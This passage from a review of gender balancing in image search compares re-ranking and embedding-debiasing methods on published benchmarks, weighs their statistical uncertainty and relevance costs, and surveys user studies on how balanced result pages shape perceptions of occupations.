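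Lian and colleagues remove only part of the gender component, because removing all of it would move each embedding further from its original meaning. Their formula sets the amount so that the remaining gender component and the shift in meaning are the same fraction of their largest possible values. When gender is a small part of the embedding, that fraction is about 38%. The match score multiplies the query's gender component by the image's, so adjusting both leaves about 15% (0.38²) of gender's direct effect. This fits their finding that adjusting images and text together works better than adjusting either alone.

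| Method | Gender labels it needs | Other preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Control sets | Only a varied choice of 8 to 24 examples | None |
| Average woman and man | A small labelled sample | None |
| Embedding from human judgments | None | Lists of phrases, 30,000 judged sets of images |
| Dropping numbers (2021) | Labelled images | None |
| Adversarial training (2022) | Labelled images | Training against a second network |
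| Removing directions (2025) | Labelled images | Training small classifiers |
| Closed-form removal (2026) | None | Gendered versions of each query |

Labels don't seem to give the removal methods much of an advantage. Lian and colleagues found that methods using labelled data were not consistently fairer than methods without it. They note that several of the methods using labels were trained on close-up faces and did badly on full-body photographs.

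### Why a gender-blind score can leave the page lopsided

Even removing all gender information from the embeddings would not produce an even split. Kong and colleagues argue that, for a fixed query, an image's score depends only on its embedding, so if the embedding contains no information about gender, neither does the score. With respect to gender, the top k is then like a random draw from the pool. If 15% of the pool are women, about 15% of the page will be women on average.

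This is why most pages in their test of 45 occupations stayed near a 70–30 gender split even after the 2021 method had removed nearly all of gender's influence on the match. Adversarial training gave similar results.

Actually removing the gender direction from the embedding is also imperfect, because the engine still relies on other features that correlate with gender. Better algebra can't fix this. Suppose women appear in half of a collection of 1,000 pictures, but in only 10 of its 100 pictures of people in hard hats. An engine that has lost the gender direction can still recognise hard hats, and it has to do so to handle a search for "construction worker". If it fills the page from those 100 pictures, about 10% of the people shown will be women. To break the link between hard hats and gender, the embedding would have to lose hard hats as well, and the engine could then no longer find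 construction workers.

A control set can give a gender a larger share of the results than it has in the pool, because it reserves places for images that resemble each example. This works only if the embeddings still place women closer to the control woman than to the control man, and removing gender from the embeddings removes that difference. A designer who wanted to use both methods would have to keep two versions of every embedding, one without gender for matching the query and the original for comparison with the control set.

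## Which methods are most balanced and most consistent across queries?

A quota with accurate gender labels produces the most even pages, and does so for nearly every query. Among the methods that don't label the searched images, selection with a control set did best in the main test, slightly ahead of determinant-based selection (DET). The evidence comes from a few tests with different images, queries and scores, so comparisons are safest within the same test.

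### A test on 96 occupations

Celis and Keswani ran the broadest comparison, in which each method chose 50 images for each of 96 occupations. The table gives the average and spread of the anti-stereotypical share across occupations. The last column, which isn't in their paper, combines the two into a typical distance from an even split, where lower is better.

| Method | Anti-stereotypical share | Spread | Typical distance from half |
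|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own top 50 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Query similarity alone | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| MMR | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| AUTOLABEL-RWD (bonus, predicted labels) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| AUTOLABEL (quota, predicted labels) | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| DET | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| MMR-balanced (control set) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| QS-balanced (control set) | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Control set alone, ignoring the query | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

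MMR did no better than query similarity alone. It replaced similar images with ones that were no more likely to show the minority gender. DET gained four points and had the smallest spread of any method.

Google's row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Google's page for a job contains only the images it returned for that job, while the other methods could choose from the roughly 9,600 images returned for all 96 jobs. Their pages for chief executives could therefore include women from Google's results for "financial analyst". Ranking by query similarity, with no attempt at balance, raised the share from 0.30 to 0.35, so the control set accounts for about ten points of QS-balanced's 15-point improvement over Google.

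The control sets improved balance much less for skin tone. QS-balanced's control set had equal numbers of images for each skin tone, but dark-skinned people made up only 17% of the people in its results, compared with 13% for query similarity alone and 16% for Google. This share varied less across queries than Google's, with a spread of 5 points instead of 9. MMR lowered the share to 9%. Celis and Keswani attribute the low shares to the collection, which has few images of dark-skinned people for most jobs.

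### Why a small spread isn't enough

A method can be consistent without being balanced. One that returned 50 men for every query would have a spread of zero. The two control-set methods show a milder version of this problem, since QS-balanced is more consistent than MMR-balanced but further from an even split. Women made up 35% of QS-balanced's results on average, with a spread of 10 points, and 40% of MMR-balanced's, with a spread of 17.

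The last column of the table takes both into account:

typical distance = √((average share − 0.5)² + spread²)

This is the root-mean-square distance of the pages from an even split. It is the same for the share of women as for the anti-stereotypical share, because pages with 30% and 70% women are equally far from half. For QS-balanced, both values are 0.18. For MMR-balanced, they are 0.20 and 0.21, which differ only because the published figures are rounded.

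The average anti-stereotypical share can be misleading on its own, as the last row of the table shows. The method in that row uses no query, so it returns the same 50 images for every job. Its published average and spread fit a page with about 30% women. That page scores 30% for each of the 52 male-dominated jobs and 70% for each of the 44 female-dominated ones, where the share counts men. The average is 48%, which is close to balanced, although the page for every job is about 20 points from 50%.

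QS-balanced benefits from the same effect. The share of women and the anti-stereotypical share together determine the share of women in each group of jobs, as they did for Google's results:

| Method | Women, male-dominated jobs | Women, female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Google, top 100 | about 27% | about 66% |
| MMR-balanced, top 50 | about 36% | about 45% |
| QS-balanced, top 50 | about 32% | about 39% |
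| Control set alone, top 50 | about 30% | about 30% |

QS-balanced changed the results for female-dominated jobs from mostly women to mostly men. The anti-stereotypical share was about 61% for those jobs (men) and 32% for male-dominated jobs (women), and the high share offsets the low one to bring the average to 45%. For male-dominated jobs such as "CEO" or "engineer", QS-balanced raised the share of women only about five percentage points above Google's, and MMR-balanced raised it about nine.

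The typical distance shows this overcorrection, but a method can score well on it without returning relevant images. Women make up about 43% of the labelled images in the whole collection, so a method that drew 50 of them at random for every query would have a typical distance of about 0.11, better than every method in the table. A balance score therefore means little unless the images are also relevant to the query.

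### How certain the differences are

The spread describes how much individual pages differ. The uncertainty of the average is much smaller because the average is taken over 96 pages. The standard error of the average is the spread divided by the square root of the number of queries. For QS-balanced, this is 0.17 / √96 ≈ 0.02, so the 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.42 to 0.48, although single pages often fall far outside that range.

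Comparing two methods calls for one more step, because both face the same queries. Suppose method A scores 10%, 30% and 50% on three queries, and method B scores 16%, 36% and 56%. Each has a spread of 20 points, so their ranges overlap almost completely. But B is six points higher on every query, and a paired comparison, which looks at the difference on each query, shows this at once. If s₁ and s₂ are the two spreads, r is the correlation between the methods' scores and n is the number of queries, the standard error of the average difference is

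√((s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂) / n)

QS-balanced's average is 0.06 higher than DET's, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. Celis and Keswani report averages and spreads but not paired differences, so the standard error of the difference depends on an assumed correlation between the two methods' scores. It is 0.023 if the scores are uncorrelated and 0.016 if their correlation is 0.5, which makes the difference 2.6 to 3.7 standard errors.

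Resampling the queries gives a similar answer without a formula. A researcher draws a sample of 96 occupations at random from the list, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the two methods on that sample. After several thousand samples, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. The same procedure works for the spread and the typical distance.

QS-balanced and DET are nearly tied on typical distance. The published figures are rounded to two decimals, so QS-balanced's unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.171 to 0.183 and DET's from 0.179 to 0.193, which means rounding alone could reverse their order. Each figure also has a standard error of a little over 0.01 if the shares roughly follow a bell curve. The gap in spread between QS-balanced (0.17) and MMR-balanced (0.20) is about 1.6 standard errors, which is also weak evidence of a real difference.

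These calculations treat the 96 pages as independent, which they aren't. Every method except Google's could use the same image on several pages, and a control set makes this more likely because it favours the same portraits for every query. In the extreme case, the control set alone produces the same page for every query, yet the formula still gives its average a standard error of 0.02, as if the 96 pages were independent. The true uncertainty for QS-balanced lies somewhere between that of one repeated page and that of 96 independent pages, so its lead in average share is less certain than 2.6 standard errors suggests.

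### Choices that could favour a method

Celis and Keswani's main results come from the best of four control sets, which probably overstates gender balance only slightly. If the four sets were equally good and their averages differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about one point too high on average. A cleaner design would choose the control set on half of the occupations and report results on the other half.

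The baselines were tuned less. MMR ran at a single setting, with equal weight on relevance and variety, and DET always chose from roughly the 150 most relevant images. More weight on variety might have helped MMR. In Karako and Manggala's case study of one query, plain MMR turned a page of only men into an even split, but only because they searched for a setting that would produce one.

Missing labels also make this comparison uncertain, as they did in the audits. About 39% of the images in the collection have no gender label, and the methods may differ in how many of these they select. For example, a control set made of clear portraits probably favours images that are easy to label.

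The test also used only one set of images, collected in December 2019, and one embedding, from the VGG-16 network. The ranking of MMR and DET could easily change with a newer embedding, because both methods depend on how far apart images of women and men are in the embedding. Srinivasan and colleagues' version of MMR, which used an embedding designed to describe people, produced pages that raters found much more diverse.

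### Shorter pages

Celis and Keswani repeated the comparison for every page length from 2 to 50 images. On occupations, both control-set methods had a higher anti-stereotypical share than the other methods at every length, so the result for gender doesn't depend on the choice of 50.

This is a little surprising for QS-balanced, because its procedure changes on short pages. The reported control set has 24 images, so on a page of 50 each control image gets two places, with two left over. A page of ten has fewer places than there are control images, so the method finds one candidate for each control image and keeps the ten with the best scores. Those ten need not be split equally between candidates for the control women and candidates for the control men.

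Google had a higher average share of dark-skinned people than QS-balanced on short pages, but QS-balanced matched or exceeded Google's share on long ones. Google's share also varied much more between jobs.

Spreads measured over different numbers of results aren't comparable. With the same proportion of missing labels, a top 10 has about six labelled images, and chance alone would give a spread of 20 points around an even split, compared with 9 points for a top 50. A method could therefore look twice as consistent simply because the researchers counted more images.

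### A test on celebrity photographs

The order of the methods was very different on CelebA, where Celis and Keswani used 37 facial attributes as queries and nearly 20,000 photographs as the pool:

| Method | Anti-stereotypical share | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Query similarity alone | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| DET | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| MMR | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| MMR-balanced | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| QS-balanced | 0.23 | 0.21 |
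| AUTOLABEL | 0.50 | 0 |

AUTOLABEL's 0.50 is probably based on predicted labels, which a quota automatically balances. If the classifier mislabelled 5% of the images in each half of the page, the errors would cancel exactly on only about one page in four, and the chance of them doing so on all 37 pages would be less than one in a billion billion.

The query "mustache" supports the same conclusion. AUTOLABEL fills half of that page with the highest-scoring images that the classifier labelled as women. Many of those images probably show men with mustaches whom the classifier mislabelled.

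AUTOLABEL is probably still the most balanced method in this test. For five of the queries, including "bald" and "goatee", almost every tagged photograph shows a man. If AUTOLABEL showed no women on those five pages and an even split on the other 32, its results would average 43% women, well above QS-balanced's 23%.

QS-balanced's 23% looks poor, but the pool explains much of it. The paper lists the share of women among the photographs with each tag. Averaged over the 37 tags, the minority gender makes up 20% of the tagged photographs. Ranking by query similarity alone cut this to 8%, and QS-balanced brought it back to about the pool share. Individual queries show the same pattern:

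| Query | Minority gender | In the pool | Query similarity alone | QS-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Men | 35% | 0% | 32% or 36% (the paper gives both) |
| Receding hairline | Women | 39% | 12% | 38% |

On this collection, the control set therefore removed only the skew that the ranking had added. That is enough if the target is the pool share, but not if it is half.

On CelebA, MMR beat query similarity alone by six points, although it had made no difference on occupations. The CelebA pictures are mostly close-up faces with little background to differ between them, which may be why more of the variety in MMR's selections involved gender.

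### MMR with labelled reference points

Karako and Manggala tested plain MMR and their own version, which compares images with an average woman and an average man, on 638 query images from a stock photo collection. For each query, both methods chose ten of the 50 nearest images. Women made up 64% of the people in plain MMR's results and 65% in the new version's, each with a 95% interval of ±2 percentage points.

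The new version made no detectable difference to gender balance. It's also unclear whether either method made the pages more balanced, because the paper doesn't report the balance before re-ranking. Women appeared in 61% of the labelled photographs that supplied the reference points, so both results are close to the collection's own balance.

The narrow intervals describe only the averages. For 638 queries, an interval of two points either way implies a spread of about 26 points between pages, so many pages were far from half. Some should have been, because the query images included photographs with tags like "men's fashion" and "girls", for which an even split isn't a sensible goal.

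### Quotas with better labels

AUTOLABEL did poorly on occupations because its classifier misclassified about 30% of the images. Kong and colleagues tested a quota with better labels on two sets of Google results, one for Kay and colleagues' 45 occupations and one for the same 96 occupations that Celis and Keswani used. They used CLIP to choose 100 images per query, then divided the difference between the numbers of women and men by the number of images on the page. A page with 81 men and 19 women scores 0.62.

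| Method | 45 occupations | 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ranking | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Learned string added to the query | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Dropping gender-related numbers | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial training of the image network | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Selection that allows for label errors | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Quota, trained classifier | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Quota, CLIP compares each image with "man" and "woman" | 0.10 | 0.12 |
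| Quota, CLIP compares each image with "male engineer" and "female engineer" | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Quota, human labels | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every quota beat every other method on both sets. If a coin flip decided the gender in each of 100 images, the average difference would be about 0.08. The best quota without human labels is at least that even on the 45 occupations. The learned string, which Berg and colleagues had trained to hide gender, had no effect.

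The CLIP ranking looks much more balanced on the 96 occupations than on the 45, mostly because of missing gender labels. Kong and colleagues count unlabeled images as neutral, so when only 61 of 100 images have a label, even a page with no women can't score above 0.61. Dividing the score of 0.36 on the 96 occupations by 0.61 gives 0.59, close to the 0.62 on the 45.

The paper doesn't report how much results vary between queries. But opposite skews can't cancel in an average of absolute differences, so a low average limits how many pages can be badly skewed. The best quota averaged 0.044 on the 96 occupations, which means at most eight pages could have had a difference of 50 images or more. It is therefore both balanced and fairly consistent.

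These results also suggest that poor labels, rather than the quota itself, limited AUTOLABEL's balance. On the same collection, AUTOLABEL was typically 22 percentage points from an even split, while the best quota here was about four points away on average, if 61% of its images had a gender label. The two studies used different page lengths and ranking models and averaged the distances differently, but those differences can't easily explain so large a gap. A page could also score well by showing few people, because the score ignores how many images have a label. But even if only half of the images had a label, the average split would be about 54 to 46.

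For skin tone, unlike gender, the trained classifier was the best source of labels. The quota that used it scored 0.10, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for the quotas with labels from CLIP and 0.50 for the CLIP ranking. The phrases that worked well for gender evidently didn't identify skin tone reliably, so a labelling method that balances one attribute may not balance another.

Kong and colleagues also tested photo captions rewritten to be gender-neutral. On Flickr30K, the average excess of men in the top 10 fell from 0.36 with CLIP to 0.30 after dropping gender-related numbers and 0.16 with their quota. On 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO, the figures were 0.26, 0.21 and 0.11. The methods rank in the same order as in the occupation tests, but these are signed averages, in which pages with more men and pages with more women cancel out, so they are weaker evidence that individual pages were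 even.

### Methods that remove gender from the embeddings

Researchers who remove gender information usually judge their methods against the pool share, because a gender-blind ranking can be expected, at best, to match the pool. In *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, Jung, Jang and Wang (2024) took 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K, made the captions gender-neutral, retrieved the top 100 images for each caption and measured Skew against each gender's share of the collection. Their method replaces the most gender-related numbers in each embedding with averages from images whose gender a classifier found hard to predict.

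In 2025, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* reran that method alongside several others in a similar test on three image-and-text models. Lower scores are better, and the paper's standard deviations are in brackets.

| Method | CLIP (ResNet-50) | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | XVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.19 (0.09) | 0.17 (0.10) | 0.24 (0.14) |
| Learned string | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.24 (0.17) |
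| Trained correction to image embeddings | 0.18 (0.12) | 0.14 (0.09) | 0.21 (0.17) |
| Dropping numbers | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.09 (0.09) | 0.22 (0.12) |
| Replacing numbers | 0.14 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.06) | 0.20 (0.12) |
| Removing five directions | 0.12 (0.08) | 0.07 (0.06) | 0.19 (0.12) |

Removing directions, the paper's own method, came first on all three models, and replacing numbers came second. The differences between the two are much smaller than the standard deviations in brackets. If those describe variation over ten runs, as the paper says, each method's average has a standard error of about a third of its standard deviation. The improvement over no correction is then about 2.8 standard errors for the second version of CLIP, 1.8 for the first and 0.8 for XVLM.

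That may be too pessimistic. The share of searches that found the right photograph varied by less than one percentage point over the runs, so it would be odd for Skew to vary by half its value or more. The figures in brackets may instead describe differences between captions, in which case the averages are more certain. The top two methods also ranked in the same order on all three models, which suggests that the difference between them is not just noise, although the three tests share the same photographs. A paired comparison by caption would settle the question.

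Lian and colleagues compared eight versions of a larger CLIP model on Flickr30K in 2026, using the top 1,000 images. The uncorrected model had a MaxSkew of 0.203. Their own method reduced it to 0.118, and dropping numbers, the method from 2021, reduced it to 0.117. They estimated the uncertainty in these scores at 0.003 to 0.005 by resampling the test images, so the two methods are tied and both are clearly better than no correction. Because MaxSkew is a logarithm, these scores mean that the over-represented gender's share of the top results fell from about 1.23 times its share of the collection to about 1.13 times.

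They also tested combinations of gender and skin tone on COCO. The score fell from 0.134 to 0.101 with their method and to 0.099 with dropping numbers, another tie. Replacing numbers barely helped, at 0.132.

### What can be compared between studies

Each study above supports some comparisons between its own methods, because it tests them on the same queries, images and labels. Results from different studies can also differ because the tests differ. For instance, a MaxSkew of 0.12 and a gender difference of 0.12 describe quite different pages, and MaxSkew is measured against the collection's gender balance while gender difference is measured against an even split.

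Oesterling and colleagues compared their selection method with MMR and other baselines on ten occupation queries, including "chief executive officer" and "nurse practitioner", with 50 images per query. At the same level of relevance, their method came closer to the target distribution than the baselines did. This fits MMR's weak result on the 96 occupations, but an average over ten queries is less precise, with a standard error about three times as large as that of an average over 96.

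Three of the studies tested the method that drops gender-related numbers, and its results give a rough idea of how much the test itself matters:

| Test | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, 45 occupations | 0.62 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Kong and colleagues, 96 occupations | 0.36 | 0.25 | 29% |
| *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.19 | 0.15 | 18% |
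| *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 47% |
| *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, XVLM | 0.24 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Lian and colleagues, CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 42% |

Kong and colleagues dropped 312 of CLIP's 512 numbers in the occupation tests, while the 2025 paper dropped 60. But even within the 2025 paper, with the same photographs and the same score, the reduction ranged from 6% to 47% depending on the model. Dropping numbers did worse than replacing them on all three models in 2025 and better in both of the 2026 tests, so which works better probably depends on the model, the page length or the score.

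## What does balancing cost in relevance, and what does it change for viewers?

To balance a page, a re-ranking method has to skip some images that the search system scored highest. How much relevance the page loses depends on how good the next images are and on how researchers measure relevance.

Celis and Keswani measured relevance in two ways. For the occupation images, they took ten reference pictures for each job and calculated the average cosine similarity between those pictures and the images on the page. For CelebA, they calculated the share of images with the queried tag, such as "smiling".

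| Method | Occupations: similarity to reference pictures | CelebA: images with the right tag |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own top 50 | 0.48 | not tested |
| MMR | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Query similarity alone | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| AUTOLABEL | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| DET | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| MMR-balanced | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| QS-balanced | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Control set alone, ignoring the query | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The CelebA column is easier to interpret. On a page of 50, about 46 images have the right tag with query similarity alone, 44 with QS-balanced and 40 with AUTOLABEL. Much of AUTOLABEL's loss probably comes from queries that no method can balance. For six of the 37 tags, including "mustache" and "heavy makeup", nearly all the tagged photographs show one gender. If half the images on the page were wrong for each of those six tags, the average share of correct images would fall by eight percentage points (6 × 0.5 /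 37), out of the 13 that AUTOLABEL lost. Where the pool had plenty of images of both genders, balancing reduced relevance only slightly. QS-balanced lost about 2% on "smiling" and "eyeglasses".

On the occupation images, a page of images chosen without using the query still scores 0.30 for relevance, so the useful range runs from 0.30 to about 0.47. QS-balanced keeps a little under half of that range, and DET keeps about three quarters. Celis and Keswani describe the loss as not very large, which is too generous given this range.

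This is partly due to the size of the collection. When a job had no images of a particular group, the method had to use images of that group from other jobs. A commercial search engine has far more images to choose from. Guilbeault told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that there are ample images online of both women and men for every occupation in the 2024 study.

### Do the reference pictures favour Google?

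Celis and Keswani say in an appendix that the reference pictures were Google's top ten results for each job, taken from the same collection, but in a footnote to the main text they say the pictures were checked by hand and came from outside the collection.

If the appendix is right, the measure compares ten of Google's 50 images with themselves, and each of those comparisons scores a perfect 1. Each job's score is based on 500 comparisons, so these ten have little effect. Without them, Google's average would fall from 0.48 to 0.47, which accounts for about 0.01 of its 0.10 lead over QS-balanced.

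The measure could also favor Google indirectly, because images from the same photo agency as Google's top ten would score well whatever they show. And if most of the reference pictures show men, the measure would count part of the intended change in gender balance as a loss of relevance.

The re-ranking methods have their own advantage because they judge relevance by similarity to the same ten pictures used to score the results. So no method that chooses from the same pool should beat query similarity alone. Plain MMR beats it by 0.01, which suggests that differences of this size mean nothing. The nine-point gap between query similarity alone and QS-balanced is much too large to dismiss this way, but it measures resemblance to ten pictures rather than how many people on the page look like they do the job.

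### The cost in caption searches

Researchers who remove gender from embeddings usually measure relevance with Recall@K. Each query is a caption written for one photograph, and Recall@K is the percentage of captions for which that photograph appears in the top K results. If the right photograph is in the top five for 910 of 1,000 captions, Recall@5 is 91%.

The first three rows of the table give Recall@5 from *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, and the last two give it from Lian and colleagues. The last column shows results for each paper's own method.

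| Model and photographs | No correction | Dropping numbers | Replacing numbers | Removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50), Flickr30K | 81.7 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32), Flickr30K | 83.1 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| XVLM, Flickr30K | 96.7 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), Flickr30K | 91.0 | 87.7 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), COCO | 83.8 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 81.1 |

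Removing directions lowered recall by less than one point in three of the five tests. In a fourth, recall rose slightly, though by less than the variation between runs. Recall fell more on COCO, where Lian and colleagues removed information about skin tone as well as gender.

In the 2026 tests, dropping numbers and removing directions reduced the gender skew on Flickr30K by the same amount, but dropping numbers lowered recall by 3.3 points and removing directions by only 0.6. Per 1,000 searches, that is 33 extra failures for dropping numbers and six for removing directions. On COCO, the extra failures per 1,000 were 77 and 27.

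Lian and colleagues also prove a limit on how far their method can weaken the match between an image and a text. They acknowledge that the limit applies to the geometry of the embeddings and doesn't guarantee any particular Recall@K.

Recall@K is an odd measure for a search like "doctor", which has no single right answer. If a researcher rewrites "a man in a white coat" as "a person in a white coat", a photograph of a woman in a white coat fits the query but counts as a miss, because the caption belongs to another picture. The measure can also be too generous, because a page scores a hit if the right photograph is fifth, even if the other four are useless.

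The two papers also measure balance and relevance at different depths. Lian and colleagues report recall for the top 5 and top 10 results, but skew for the top 1,000. A method could protect its recall by leaving the first ten results almost unchanged and doing most of its balancing further down. Their figures don't rule this out, so the small loss of relevance and the lower skew may occur in different parts of the list.

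### How people rate balanced pages

Similarity scores and recall don't measure how people searching respond to the results. In their third study, Kay and colleagues built pages of eight images from Google's results and changed only the gender mix. For each job they made up to seven versions: all men, all women, an even split, Google's proportions, the workforce's proportions, and the reverse of the last two. Each participant saw only one version for each job, so that they wouldn't notice the manipulation. They chose an image to illustrate the job in a business presentation, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the page matched the search term.

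Participants tended to choose images that fitted the stereotype. The odds of choosing a picture of a man were about twice as high for a job with 90% men as for one with 10% men, after the researchers allowed for how professional, attractive or odd each picture looked. Participants showed no general preference for pictures of men or women, and male and female participants chose similarly.

The ratings followed the same pattern. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of adding women to a page depends on the job. If b is the share of women in the job, moving from a page of only men to a page of only women changes the log-odds of a higher rating by

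−2.255 + 5.321b

This is zero when b is about 0.42. Below that, more women on the page lowers the ratings, and above it, more women raises them. The formula also gives a rough price for an even split, compared with a page that matches the workforce:

| Women in the job | Change to the page | Odds of a higher rating, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% to 50% women | 0.50 |
| 30% | 30% to 50% women | 0.88 |
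| 70% | 70% to 50% women | 0.75 |
| 90% | 90% to 50% women | 0.36 |

Kay and colleagues don't report these multipliers, but they follow from the published coefficients for female participants. The multipliers are imprecise because the standard error of the second coefficient is about a third of its size. Still, they suggest that balancing would reduce relevance a little for a job that is already fairly mixed and a lot for plumbers or nurses, whose results would change most.

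The task required a typical picture, so it probably made balancing seem to reduce relevance more than it would for some searches. A student browsing careers might rate the same page differently, and Kay and colleagues acknowledge that users with other goals may want other pictures.

### Better numbers, worse pictures

Adding pictures of women to a page of engineers helps less if those pictures are worse. Kay and colleagues tested for this in their second study. They took the top eight pictures of each gender for each job and asked at least three people to rate each picture on eight adjectives, including "professional", "competent", "sexy" and "inappropriate".

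Raters saw the people pictured as more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate and provocative, when their gender made up a larger share of the job. The differences were slight, but they affected both men in female-dominated jobs and women in male-dominated ones.

Kay and colleagues offer two explanations. The pictures may really be worse, like the sexualized images of construction workers in their collection, or raters may see an ordinary picture of a female mechanic as less professional because they don't expect one. A designer can fix the first problem by replacing the pictures, but can't do much about viewers' prejudice.

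A quota may worsen the first problem when the pool has few good pictures of women at work. The results can then contain equal numbers of men and women, even though some of the women, unlike the men, look like models posing with tools rather than engineers.

Auditors can measure some aspects of portrayal separately. Ulloa and colleagues, for example, developed an automatic estimate of how much of the visible body the face takes up, to compare how prominently search engines show women's and men's faces. A measure like this wouldn't detect a costume or a silly pose. Ratings like those of Kay and colleagues would, but several people have to rate each picture.

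### What one page does to an estimate

Supporters of balanced results hope they will change what people believe about jobs. In their fourth study, Kay and colleagues asked participants what percentage of workers in a job were women, and mixed in questions about education, growth and prestige to hide the study's purpose. Two weeks later, participants saw a manipulated page of image results for the same job, chose a picture and immediately answered the questions again.

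Their first estimates were already good, and the actual workforce figures accounted for about 72% of the variation in them. The model for the second estimate, in percentage points, is

second estimate = 7.4 + 0.07 × women on the page + 0.80 × first estimate

Someone who first guessed 10% would guess about 16% after seeing a page with 10% women and about 19% after seeing an evenly split page, a difference of just under three points. Replacing an all-male page with an all-female one raises the guess by only seven points, with a 95% interval of roughly two to twelve.

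The shift of about 7% that Kay and colleagues report is the effect of the most extreme change possible, not of a typical balanced page. The study also doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Participants saw the page after the two-week gap and gave their second estimate straight afterwards, and the researchers didn't ask again later.

### Unfamiliar jobs and hiring choices

Vlasceanu and Amodio studied professions that few people have heard of, because people already know roughly who works as a nurse, and a page of pictures is unlikely to change their minds. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, they ran three experiments between December 2021 and February 2022, with 130, 137 and 128 participants. They showed participants invented screenshots of Google results for these professions and asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job.

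Participants who saw more balanced results were more likely to think that women did the job, and they also chose to hire more women. But the hiring was hypothetical. A real employer would have a CV, an interview and some knowledge of the job, so the effect is probably close to the largest that a page of images could have.

The samples were also small. If each experiment split its participants into two equal groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The summary mentions no follow-up, so the experiments are evidence only about first impressions.

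### Searching for images instead of text

*Las imágenes en Internet amplifican los sesgos de género* (Macho Stadler, 2026) describes an experiment from the 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues. More than 400 people looked up occupations on Google. One group could use only images and another read text descriptions. Everyone then reported which gender they associated with each job.

The people who had searched for images gave more stereotyped answers. For instance, both groups associated models with women, but the association was almost twice as strong in the image group. Macho Stadler suggests that text can leave gender out, while a photograph of a person nearly always implies one.

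According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the difference was still measurable three days later, the longest follow-up reported for any of these experiments. This shows that people weren't just repeating what was on the screen, but three days is far too short to measure any effect on career choices.

The experiment provides only limited evidence for balancing because it compared images with text, rather than balanced images with unbalanced ones. A page with five women and five men might have weakened the stereotype, or participants might have paid more attention to gender because they could see it. Guilbeault told Stanford that the exact mechanism is hard to pinpoint. The fourth study by Kay and colleagues is a better test of balancing because it varied only the gender mix, and it found only a small effect.

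### Whether viewers feel they would belong

A page of image results can affect viewers without changing their estimate of how many women work in a profession. Someone may know that 20% of engineers are women and still feel more welcome in the profession after seeing pictures of several women engineers at work.

In the second study of *An Image of Society*, Metaxa and colleagues varied the shares of women and of people of color in image results for an occupation, then asked participants for their impressions of the occupation and whether they would feel they belonged in it. Both shares affected the answers, and so did the participants' gender and race.

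An average over all viewers can therefore obscure an effect on one group. If a balanced page strengthened women's sense of belonging in a job and left men's unchanged, the average over equal numbers of women and men would show only half of the benefit to women. Average satisfaction ratings have the same problem, so a company that tests a new ranking on its whole audience could reject a change that a minority of its users value a great deal.

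### Tests on real users

All of these experiments gave people a task. A company can instead show diversified results to some users and compare how often they and other users click, save images or return.

*Representation Online Matters* (2023) describes a system that Pinterest has used on a large scale to show images with a wider range of skin tones. Software estimates the skin tones in each picture, and the system uses these estimates to diversify the results. The system's developers believe it was the first of its kind in production. Pinterest applied it to search, related product recommendations and the first page that new users see.

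The system varies skin tone, so engagement with it doesn't show how people would respond to a gender-balanced page of engineers. Fashion is also an unusually favourable setting, because a shopper may want to see a dress on someone who looks like her, which makes variety part of relevance. For "plumber", variety and relevance conflict, according to the ratings that Kay and colleagues collected.

Engagement is an imperfect measure of relevance. People may click on a picture because it is useful, surprising or ridiculous, and a sexualized picture of a construction worker may well get more clicks than a realistic one.

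### Present ratings against later benefits

The case against balancing is strongest for jobs with a very uneven gender split. If 10% of workers in a job are women and the results page shows an even split, then by the figures above, the odds of a higher rating fall by half, while the viewer's estimate of women's share rises by about three points. If that estimate was already accurate, the page makes it less accurate. A search company could reasonably conclude that balancing would annoy its users and slightly misinform them, for no clear gain.

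Supporters can reply that a single page is the wrong unit to study, because people see thousands of pictures of workers over the years. Cultivation theory, from television research, predicts that repeated portrayals gradually shape what viewers consider normal. If so, ratings might recover. This is plausible, but a three-day follow-up can't test it. Small effects might add up, or each might fade before the next search.

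Supporters can also argue that helping a girl picture herself as an engineer matters more than accurate estimates, even if she comes away with a slightly wrong percentage of women in the field. The results on belonging in *An Image of Society* make this the more promising argument, although feeling welcome for a few minutes may not affect which degree someone chooses.

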